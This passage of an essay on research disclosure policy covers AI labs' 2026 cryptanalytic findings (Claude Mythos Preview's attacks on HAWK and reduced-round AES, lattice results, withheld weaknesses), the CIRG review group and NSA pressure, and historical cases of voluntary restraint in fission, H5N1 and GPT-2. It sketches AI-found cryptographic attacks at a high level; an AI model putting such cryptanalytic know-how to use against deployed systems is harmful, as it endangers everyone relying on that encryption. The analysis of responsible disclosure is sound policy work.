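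Trusted review restores less trust when the reviewers can't show their reasons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and told readers that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had hidden nothing important to its conclusions. In November METR could not say this about Anthropic. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research had been low in July, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the company's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. METR acknowledged that readers had to take much of this on its word, "much more than would be ideal".

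METR's readers at least knew what kind of evidence was missing. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its work and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted parts. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The critics of DES had nothing like this. If an independent reviewer had been able to tell them in 1977 that the cipher's tables were sound, that the key was shorter than IBM had wanted, and that the reasons for the tables had to stay secret, they would not have spent years arguing about the wrong part of the cipher.

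## Cryptographic weaknesses that AI laboratories found and withheld

In December 2026 the people who rely on ordinary encryption were in much the same position as the critics of DES. The US government confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in some of it, but nobody would say officially which systems had them or how an attack would work. A few months earlier, Anthropic had published two other attacks in full.

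### The attacks of July

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview improved the best attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Anthropic had not released the model to the general public.

HAWK was a candidate in a NIST contest for digital signatures that resist quantum computers, and experts had examined it for two years. It uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. The designers disguised a highly structured lattice, and an attacker has to work out that the disguised version and the original have the same shape. Mythos found a symmetry in the lattice, a way to move it so that it lands exactly on itself, as a square does after a quarter turn. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker who could find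 it efficiently, but they did not know whether anyone could.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the number of operations needed to recover a private key fell from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Recovering keys for the larger versions remained impractical. But the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the intended security, and HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that they withdrew HAWK from the standardisation process.

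The AES result was much further from practical use. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles each message in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with seven. Mythos found a way for the attacker to skip guessing a value that has 256 possibilities, which made the attack 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take about 10¹⁵ years at a billion messages a second.

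Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed both results the next day in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). He thought the HAWK attack was very meaningful and the AES attack was only a small step beyond work from 2013. He was struck that the HAWK attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. He also warned that too few people had studied the hard problems behind public-key cryptography, even RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remained to be found.

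Neither attack took much specialist knowledge to find. The researcher who supervised the HAWK project was not an expert in lattices, and the work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The AES project cost about the same. Mythos worked on it almost alone for a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct. A review process would have the same trouble, since reviewers cannot judge how dangerous an attack is until someone has checked that it works.

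Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave US officials and industry partners advance copies of the research. In July it released both papers, code that demonstrates the HAWK attack, and the reasoning Mythos wrote out when it found the main idea for the AES attack. It mentioned other results, including an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, but withheld the details because it was still studying them. Anthropic ended the post by asking what researchers should do if a model found an attack that immediately affected systems in use.

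### The lattice results and a new review group

On 16 November Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers a set of results about lattice cryptography, the basis of NIST's main post-quantum standards. It published the results on 30 November.

Rumours started in between. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) recounts that on 26 November *Nature* speculated about a devastating breakthrough. Then Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, linked to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The site listed eminent cryptographers and a "forthcoming" statement, which many people took as a sign that something terrible had happened. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that Weis then wrote that the group was independent of Anthropic and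 that he had not meant his post as an announcement.

CIRG advises on how to disclose a break, how to communicate with the people it affects, and how to make systems easier to repair. At the end of November it had 21 members from the United States, Europe and Asia, nearly all of them academics. They include Green, Dan Boneh of Stanford, Nadia Heninger of the University of California at San Diego and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research. Members serve in a personal capacity, and none lists an affiliation with a government agency or a leading AI company. Cipher Deavours complained that few members of the 1980 study group knew any cryptology, a criticism that would not apply to CIRG.

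CIRG's procedure is much less clear. Otto found nothing on its website about how it chooses incidents, how it will publish its findings or whether it has any formal authority. The site also has nothing on how the group picks its members or what a member with a conflict of interest should do.

Its first statement, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), came out on the same day as the results. The most important of these was a quantum algorithm for attacking certain structured lattices. Each lattice of this kind has k components of size n, and for a fixed k the attack's cost grows roughly as

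n^(c·log n)

where c is a constant. This is far slower than exponential growth. If c were 1, with logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the cost from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, while a cost of 2ⁿ would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². But an attack can grow slowly and still be hopelessly expensive at the sizes people use. If c were 20 (a made-up value), the cost at n = 256 would already be 2¹²⁸⁰.

CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of the two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Those standards also keep n at 256 and gain security by adding components, which increases the computation this attack needs. Ryan (2026), the researcher who had forged a proof to show the flaws in Google's checking program, agreed in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the results do not break lattice-based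 cryptography.

CIRG expected people to improve the attack soon but did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. It recommended that organisations continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support, and combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. It also asked AI laboratories to report which systems had resisted their attacks and how much effort they had spent on each. Laboratories have little reason to publish failed attacks, but people have some reason to trust a cipher that a strong model has attacked for a thousand hours without breaking.

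This was selective circulation, much as Hobbhahn and Chan had proposed. The cryptographers had the results for two weeks before publication, so the public got an expert assessment along with the mathematics. The weak point was what outsiders inferred while they waited.

### What officials and companies confirmed in December

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which handle the government's classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. One reason it gave was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, according to the release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). In a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices, the NSA added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak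 and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

Eight technology companies supported the government's advice the same day (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026). British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and said it posed no immediate threat. On 3 December NIST said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon set earlier dates for retiring older standards. It did not name the algorithms with the newly discovered weaknesses.

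In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in recent months. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, so no software update to the existing ciphers would remove them. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the November lattice results. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. They would withhold their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography.

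The companies and the government agree publicly that the weaknesses exist, affect systems in use and are not an emergency. Outsiders can't check how serious the weaknesses are, and the people saying there is no immediate threat are the ones keeping the details secret. The companies have brought forward the replacement of their cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests some urgency.

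### What is only reported or inferred

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, gives an account from two anonymous sources of what the NSA had asked the laboratories to do. It followed several earlier press reports, which Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, puts in order. People outside the companies were meanwhile trying to guess which algorithm had the weakness, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected their guesses. These were the main unconfirmed claims on 7 December:

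| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on breaking cryptography at the NSA's request | Two anonymous sources; *The New York Times* had earlier reported the request to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Anthropic's pause began in October | One of those sources |
| Google's research almost stopped in November | Both sources |
| The NSA has sent the companies proposed rules | Both sources |
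| The laboratories told the NSA that they could plausibly break encryption | Axios, as summarised by Constantin |
| The discovery affects RSA and elliptic curves | Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed but advised people only to "assume" this |
| It is an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves | Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred this from the NSA's guidance |
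| Somebody has broken P-256, a widely used elliptic curve | Bruce Schneier, from a source he considers reliable |

The proposed rules would require government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry. They would let the NSA see significant code-breaking results first and limit customers' use of AI models to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether the government intended to make the rules formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. The NSA, Google and Anthropic did not answer its questions.

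Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to confirming the government's role when he said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Soghoian writes that the NSA has "shut down" the research, but Reuters' sources described a pause at the agency's request, which a company can at least formally refuse.

The date of Anthropic's pause is puzzling because, if it stopped in October, it still shared new lattice results in November and published them two weeks later. It may have finished that work before the pause, or the pause may have covered only attacks on cryptography already in use. In the second case, officials were more worried about particular targets than about AI cryptanalysis in general.

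A first look would give the NSA more than it got from the voluntary review of 1981, which let authors send a paper to the agency and a journal at the same time. A clearance requirement would go further. Governments often require clearances for secret government work but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. One of Reuters' sources said that officials might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers and then bar them from reading it.

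### The rule the laboratories seem to have followed

Taken together, the disclosures suggest that the companies considered whether an attack threatened a system in use and what defenders could do about it.

| Finding | Danger to systems in use | What defenders could do | What Anthropic or OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | None, because nobody had deployed it | Enlarge the keys or withdraw the scheme | Full method and code |
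| Seven-round AES | None, because real AES has at least ten rounds | Nothing needed | Full method and the model's reasoning |
| Structured lattices | None at present, because the attack is far too expensive | Choose larger versions or combine schemes | The mathematical results, after two weeks |
| The weaknesses confirmed in December | Some, but not immediate | Replace the cryptography, which may take years | Only that the weaknesses exist |

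The short period of secrecy that is usual for software flaws would not be enough for the weaknesses confirmed in December, because replacing a public-key system means changing browsers, servers, bank cards and a lot of equipment that nobody has looked at for years. The companies told defenders to move to post-quantum cryptography, which was the instruction they needed most, and withheld what an attacker would need.

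That instruction works even when the method is withheld, but it helps some people less than others. A hospital that can replace only part of its equipment this year would want to know whether to start with the machines that use RSA or the ones that use elliptic curves. If the weakness is only in P-256, which is an elliptic curve, the hospital should start with the elliptic-curve machines, but it has no way to know that.

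Google's decision in March to withhold its quantum circuits roughly fits the same rule. Nobody had a computer that could run them, but Anthropic published a lattice attack that also needs a quantum computer. The two cases probably differ because several companies hope to build a machine large enough for Google's attack, while the lattice attack needs one far larger than any now planned.

However, the evidence also fits a simpler rule, that laboratories publish unless the government objects. Anthropic showed officials its July results before releasing them, and the companies consulted officials closely about what to disclose in December. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld only the findings that endangered systems in use, which were presumably also the ones that interested the NSA most. To separate the two explanations, outsiders would need a case in which officials wanted a harmless result kept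 secret or a dangerous one published.

The rule also gives little guidance on capability gains. The finding about idle attention heads doesn't endanger a system in use, so a team following the rule would publish it. The danger is that other developers will build stronger models sooner, which patching a system can't prevent.

### The dispute over secrecy

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that a laboratory should be careful with an attack on a deployed system while others assess it and prepare, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that adversaries can make similar discoveries whether or not American companies stop looking.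 She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on it.

Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument approvingly in their statement the next day. If the reports of a pause are right, the two companies had agreed to do what she argued against.

Fear of theft would explain much of the government's position. The NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt when they can. New ciphers can't protect messages that adversaries have already recorded, so a stolen method could expose years of old traffic even after everyone had moved to new systems. The best reason to pause the research as well as the publication is that thieves can't steal a method no one has worked out. Officials have not publicly given fear of theft as a reason, but it fits the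 proposed clearances and the companies' tighter security.

Goldwasser's argument only partly answers it. A pause does not stop a foreign laboratory from finding the attack, but it could stop one from getting the attack without doing the work. The value of a pause depends on how far behind foreign laboratories are. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by only 90 days. If that holds for cryptography, the pause at Anthropic had already used up most of the lead by December.

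The pause also becomes more harmful during a migration. Most of the world is about to depend on lattice-based standards, and friendly researchers need to attack those standards hard before then. CIRG asked for more of this work on 30 November. If the reports are accurate, three of the companies best equipped to do it have largely stopped, or have at least stopped the parts that matter most to the NSA.

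Mallory Knodel focuses on what people say while experts are still assessing a finding. A correct proof may have no practical effect on security, as the lattice results showed, and a few days of speculation damaged trust in encryption more than the results did. She wishes everyone had waited for the disclosure, writing that "sometimes responsible communication means waiting to communicate," and she thinks journalists should rely on independent cryptographers and standards bodies.

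Her example is less clear than it looks. On 28 November, *The Guardian* described rumours of significant cryptographic findings at AI laboratories, and within four days the government confirmed that such findings existed, separate from the lattice results. Some of the rumours were surely exaggerated. But readers would have been wrong to take CIRG's reassuring statement as the end of the matter, because it covered only the results Anthropic was about to publish. It is easier to ask people to wait if they know that somebody independent will speak by a certain date and what that person will cover.

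Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, thinks the silence is causing harm. People who know only that something is wrong may replace their systems in a panic, and a rushed replacement costs more and can take important services down. He understands that the cryptographers who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to the biggest event in their field if they spoke. That risk gives them a reason to stay quiet even about things they could safely disclose.

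Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk about what they learn, and he wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA, and its two missions give it a possible reason to keep a weakness secret. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, and only people with classified access know whether the NSA had already found them. Soghoian also thinks the US government's process for deciding whether to report or exploit a flaw favors secrecy. NIST would probably be more widely trusted, although it was slow to act on Dual EC.

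Briefed experts could name the algorithms, estimate the cost of an attack, and say whether they agree that nobody needs to hurry, all without explaining how the attack works. Naming an algorithm, as Google's announcement in March did, tells everyone where to search. That may do less harm now. If Valsorda's inference is correct, the NSA already revealed the target by listing which algorithms its contractors should remove.

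### What two separate discoveries show

The companies said that each had separately found weaknesses, but they did not say that the weaknesses were the same, and they withheld the dates. We therefore cannot infer from their statements that two laboratories found the same weakness within months of each other, or that a third will soon find it.

If both laboratories found the same weakness, it was probably easy for the best models of 2026 to find, and it will not stay secret for long. If they found different ones, each might be hard to find again, which would help anyone who hopes to keep a particular attack secret. But there may also be many more to find, which would be worse for anyone who depends on the old cryptography.

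Ecologists use a formula for estimating how many fish are in a lake from two catches, and it would help here. If one company found a weaknesses, the other found b, and m were in both sets, the total number is about

N ≈ a × b / m

Suppose one company found four weaknesses and the other found five. If they had two in common, the estimated total is ten. Together they would have found seven different weaknesses, leaving about three undiscovered. If they had only one in common, the estimate is 20, leaving about 12. The formula assumes independent searches, but AI models tend to find and miss the same flaws, so the true total would probably be higher. The companies could publish their two counts and the number in common without revealing any method.

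The two laboratories are also unusual searchers, because they have exceptionally strong unreleased models and were deliberately testing them on cryptography. Their experience is weak evidence about a group that had weaker models and did not think to look, although everyone has known to look since 2 December.

HAWK is a clearer example of rediscovery. Daan van Gent, a cryptographer who had worked with a colleague on attacks against it, later thought they had been one modest step short. Leiden University says someone reached results similar to the model's "later that week". It does not say whether that person had seen Anthropic's attack, but several people were evidently close. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, pointed out that the last step is often easier than finding the right direction.

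The dates that the companies withheld would show how much time defenders have left. If Anthropic paused its research in October because it had found a weakness, a laboratory 90 days behind would find the same weakness by the end of January 2027, assuming that it tried the same target and that a general lag in ability applies to a single discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing their own cryptography until the first half of 2027, and most organisations will probably take longer.

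## Voluntary restraint outside cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic can keep their cryptographic attacks secret only if everyone else who finds them does the same. Nuclear physicists faced this problem in 1939, as did flu researchers in 2011 and OpenAI with GPT-2 in 2019. In all three cases, people withheld work although no law required it, much as cryptographers did when they sent their papers to the NSA in the 1980s.

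### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

In a nuclear chain reaction, a neutron splits a nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split more nuclei. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the idea in 1933, before anyone had discovered fission, and feared that it would lead to bombs. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought such a reaction would never work.

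Weart's *Scientists with a secret* recounts that after news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that the danger was real.

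On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the only other group running the same kind of experiment, in Paris. He said he might cable later to propose that they stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about his own work on fission, but he didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had just found the same thing.

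Fermi disliked secrecy but deferred to the majority of his colleagues, so Columbia asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers. On 31 March Szilard and his friends cabled Paris with a full plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would get copies in the meantime. Hobbhahn and Chan proposed this kind of selective circulation for interpretability 84 years later. A rival group in Washington and leading British physicists agreed to take part. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

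Joliot refused. His group believed in open science and doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact, especially since the request seemed to come from two refugees with no official standing. If others published first, the group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. It also expected copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A press release had also convinced the French that the Washington group had already announced the important result. Szilard explained that this was a mistake, but Joliot cabled back that he wanted to publish now.

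Columbia then released its papers. On 22 April the French group published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), enough to make a chain reaction look possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. A week later, according to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), German officials held a secret meeting on fission.

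Szilard had more success in 1940, after war began in Europe. In February he held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. That spring he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement of how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked him to comply. In May Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, that would also undergo fission.

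In June the *Physical Review* published a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, describing the first step of the process that Turner had kept quiet about. They had not noticed that their work had anything to do with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which increased support for a review committee that Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was setting up.

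According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of 1945, journal editors who were unsure about a paper on fission sent it to Breit. He usually circulated it to five other scientists and then told the editor whether to print it. A limited number of researchers could read the sensitive papers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates so that the authors would get credit. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists extra, because they gave up more than established ones when they held back a paper.

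Smyth reports complete cooperation and calls the arrangement very successful. But it remained the only control for just a very short time. Quist notes in *Security Classification of Information* that by August 1940 the government committee in charge of uranium research had adopted the Army's and Navy's secrecy rules, and that it required security clearances for key staff. Most American physicists eventually joined secret war work, and papers almost stopped reaching Breit.

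### What the withheld fission papers changed

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was much easier to get than heavy water, the main alternative. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found in April 1940 that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured much higher absorption, and the German project settled on heavy water but never had enough of it. Weart therefore thinks publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

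Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this. Both sides let neutrons spread through graphite, measured how far they got, and calculated absorption from

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here σₐ is how readily the material absorbs neutrons, σₛ is how readily carbon scatters them, N is the number of atoms in a given volume, and L is the distance the neutrons typically spread. Both sides used a value for σₛ that was too low, so their figures for absorption were about 20% too high. Bothe measured 9.2 millibarns (the unit for absorption) for his graphite, and the corrected figure is 7.7. A German physicist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8, so this graphite would have been barely usable even without the error.

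After the same correction, the American graphites had absorption cross sections between 4.1 and 5.5 millibarns, because they contained less boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons very strongly. The best were made from an unusually pure petroleum coke that a Pennsylvania company produced. Germany had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940. Fermi's secret figure was 3.0 millibarns, close to the modern value for pure carbon. Park and colleagues think it resulted from experimental errors, since the graphite he tested must have absorbed more.

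German scientists would have learned little they could use from Fermi's paper. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted a value of 3 for pure carbon, and by April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle had found boron in the graphite Bothe used. When the German Army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurities but considered purer carbon practically impossible to make. An American result might have persuaded German scientists to search sooner and harder for a purer source. But Ord notes that Soviet scientists correctly described graphite's value as a moderator in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and nobody who needed the information seems to have noticed.

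According to Ord, German scientists had also thought of a plutonium bomb by July 1940, two months after Turner wrote his paper. A lack of equipment held them back more than a lack of information. They looked for plutonium but found none because they had no neutron source strong enough to make it.

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried new papers on nuclear physics, and concluded from their absence that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet research. Stalin authorised the restart in September, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. Soviet spies were also reporting on the British and American work, and a review of David Holloway's history in The New York Review of Books says it is unclear how much difference the letter made by itself.

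Flerov's clue was easy to spot. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. Smaller omissions can be informative too. The first release of Smyth's report mentioned reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials cut the sentence from the second release, and Soviet readers who compared the two learned that the problem was important. An AI laboratory that published regularly on attention heads and then stopped would give its competitors a similar hint.

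### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for flu in humans. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

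That autumn the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, examined both papers. According to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board favours unrestricted publication unless people could directly misuse the information to create a significant risk in the near term, or the risk is too great for any benefit to justify. For these papers, it recommended publishing the conclusions without the details someone would need to make the virus. The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports.

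In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which lasted about a year. The pause covered new experiments, and both men continued to defend the research they had already done.

The authors presented more data at a World Health Organization meeting in February and then revised their papers. The board met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned the authors and heard a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

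The members split partly over whether Fouchier's altered viruses were both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought they were, but to the majority they did not appear to be. All 18 voting members had the same manuscript and could question its author, so better access would not have settled the disagreement. The majority also expected the data to help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses. The minority replied that surveillance was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread, and that officials who concentrated on the laboratory's mutations might overlook others.

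Redaction also had a practical problem. Health officials in countries where H5N1 circulates might have needed the details the board had wanted to remove, and nobody had a secure, legal way to send them only to those officials. The board worried that these countries would think the United States was withholding useful health information from them, and would share less in return.

The US health secretary accepted the board's new advice in April. HealthDay's *U.S. gives green light to publish* (2012) reported that *Science* was still waiting for Dutch regulators to decide. Fouchier had said he would publish without the export licence the Dutch government demanded, but he then applied for one and got it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, about half a year after the board advised redaction.

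Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the policy questions, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*. The board thought institutions should look for such risks early in a project, well before anyone has a manuscript. Later American policy moved in that direction. From 2014 to 2017, the government paused funding for certain experiments that could make flu and some other viruses more dangerous.

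### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2 with its paper in February 2019. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI made these decisions itself, though it gave a few university groups early access so they could study possible misuse.

OpenAI withheld the trained model but published the main ideas behind it, so anyone with enough text and computing power could try to build another. In June Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later the head of Conjecture, announced that he had trained a model of the same size and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff and others, though his model also turned out to be worse than the original. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently been students at Brown University, released their own version, which took about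 $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train. Leahy's restraint therefore delayed a public replica by less than two months.

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but this doesn't show that the delay prevented any. GPT-2's text often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, so a propagandist might have found it easier to hire writers, and OpenAI couldn't see what people did with copies on their own computers. A comparable model had also been public for more than two months by then without any obvious harm.

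Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, describe a field divided over the staged release of GPT-2. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought much of the disagreement came from different beliefs about how dangerous the research was, whether restricting it would work, and whether much stronger models were coming soon. Someone who expected stronger models could support the staged release as practice, even if GPT-2 was harmless.

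The stronger models did come, and GPT-2 now looks harmless. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it in a day for $672. In 2025 OpenAI cited GPT-2 as a case where it had been far more cautious than the model's abilities seemed to require. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected that the staged release had been reasonable given what people knew in 2019.

Machine-learning researchers were fairly open to review at the time. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 of them in September and October 2019, after the August replica and before OpenAI released the full model. About 59% agreed that research institutions should practise prepublication review, though only 20% agreed strongly. The question described review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing and did not mention any power to block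 a paper.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 84% of respondents thought authors must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% thought so of the trained model. OpenAI had withheld the trained model, the part researchers were least likely to insist on. A finding about why attention heads become idle is almost entirely explanation and method, so a team that withheld it would probably meet much more resistance. However, the survey is seven years old, and only 17% of those contacted took part.

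### When restraint lasted

The table compares these cases with the NSA's voluntary review, which drew objections to only a few papers.

| Case | Who had to cooperate | Who bore the cost | Was there a defence? | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories in four countries | Authors, who risked losing credit and funding | No | No, it collapsed within weeks |
| Fission, from 1940 | American physicists and journal editors | Authors, who expected credit later | No | Yes, with official secrecy from August 1940 |
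| Cryptography, from 1981 | Authors in a small field | Authors whose papers drew objections | Yes for users of weak ciphers, but not for the NSA's codebreaking | Mostly, for about a decade |
| H5N1 | Two teams and two journals | The authors, and health officials who wanted the data | Partly, through vaccines and surveillance | For about half a year |
| GPT-2 | Anyone able to train a similar model | Researchers who wanted the full model | Partly, through software that detects machine-written text | For six months, until outsiders released a replica |

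In 1939, Szilard proposed nearly the same plan for withholding fission research as Breit did in 1940. Szilard's plan failed because physicists at Columbia gained little by holding back results that physicists in Paris were about to publish. By June 1940, German troops were overrunning France, few American physicists still needed persuading that the danger was real, and Breit could reach nearly all of them through a few journal editors. OpenAI had no comparable way to restrict publication in 2019, because people who wanted to release a copy of GPT-2 could put it online themselves.

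Restraint can end sooner when a finding is useful for defence, because people then have a good reason to want the details. The biosecurity board changed its advice partly because it came to think the data would help health officials. Nobody could have used Turner's paper to protect a city from a plutonium bomb. A more efficient AI architecture is closer to Turner's paper in this respect, but many companies could build one, so keeping it private would be more like withholding GPT-2.

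Governments also had some power over the researchers in all the cases where restraint lasted longest. The physicists soon worked under government contracts, many cryptographers depended on federal grants, and the US National Institutes of Health had paid for both flu studies, so it is hard to say how long any of these groups would have held back entirely by choice.

Five episodes are too few to separate these influences, especially since the longest-lasting restraint came during a world war. The most successful secrets may also be missing from the record, as with the history of rediscovery.

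## What a review process for interpretability findings would need

The voluntary review of cryptography papers lasted about a decade, but it had advantages that interpretability lacks. The field was small, and most of its researchers worked together. Wallerstein also pointed out that the NSA used cryptography itself, so its staff could judge how a result would affect their work, and that few papers would interfere with it.

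Dangerous papers may be as rare in interpretability as in cryptography, but the people who write them are much harder to reach. They work at competing companies, at universities and alone, and many announce results on forums that no journal editor controls. The best judges of whether a finding would make models cheaper are engineers at the companies that would profit from it. No agency today is like the NSA in 1981, which had the expertise to assess nearly every cryptography paper and had no product to sell.

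The remedies also differ. Delaying publication of an attack on a cipher gives people time to replace the cipher, even if that takes years. A capability gain has no equivalent fix, because once other developers learn how to build a model with far fewer attention heads, that knowledge can't be taken back. A delay may still help if safety researchers catch up in the meantime, but they can't say when that will be.

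A laboratory can also use what it withholds. If the company with the idle attention heads keeps its redesign secret, it can train its next model with the redesign and profit for as long as its competitors lack it. The capability gain still happens, but only at one company. A review would therefore need to cover internal use as well as publication.

### When publication helps defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the same thing anyway or lack the skill and equipment to use it. Defenders gain little if no good remedy exists or if it would cost too much to spread.

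On this comparison, publishing a software flaw often makes sense. Developers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. The case for publishing is much weaker with physical locks. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the fault in the Clipper chip, showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only simple and fully effective remedy he knew of was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing the locks by hand.

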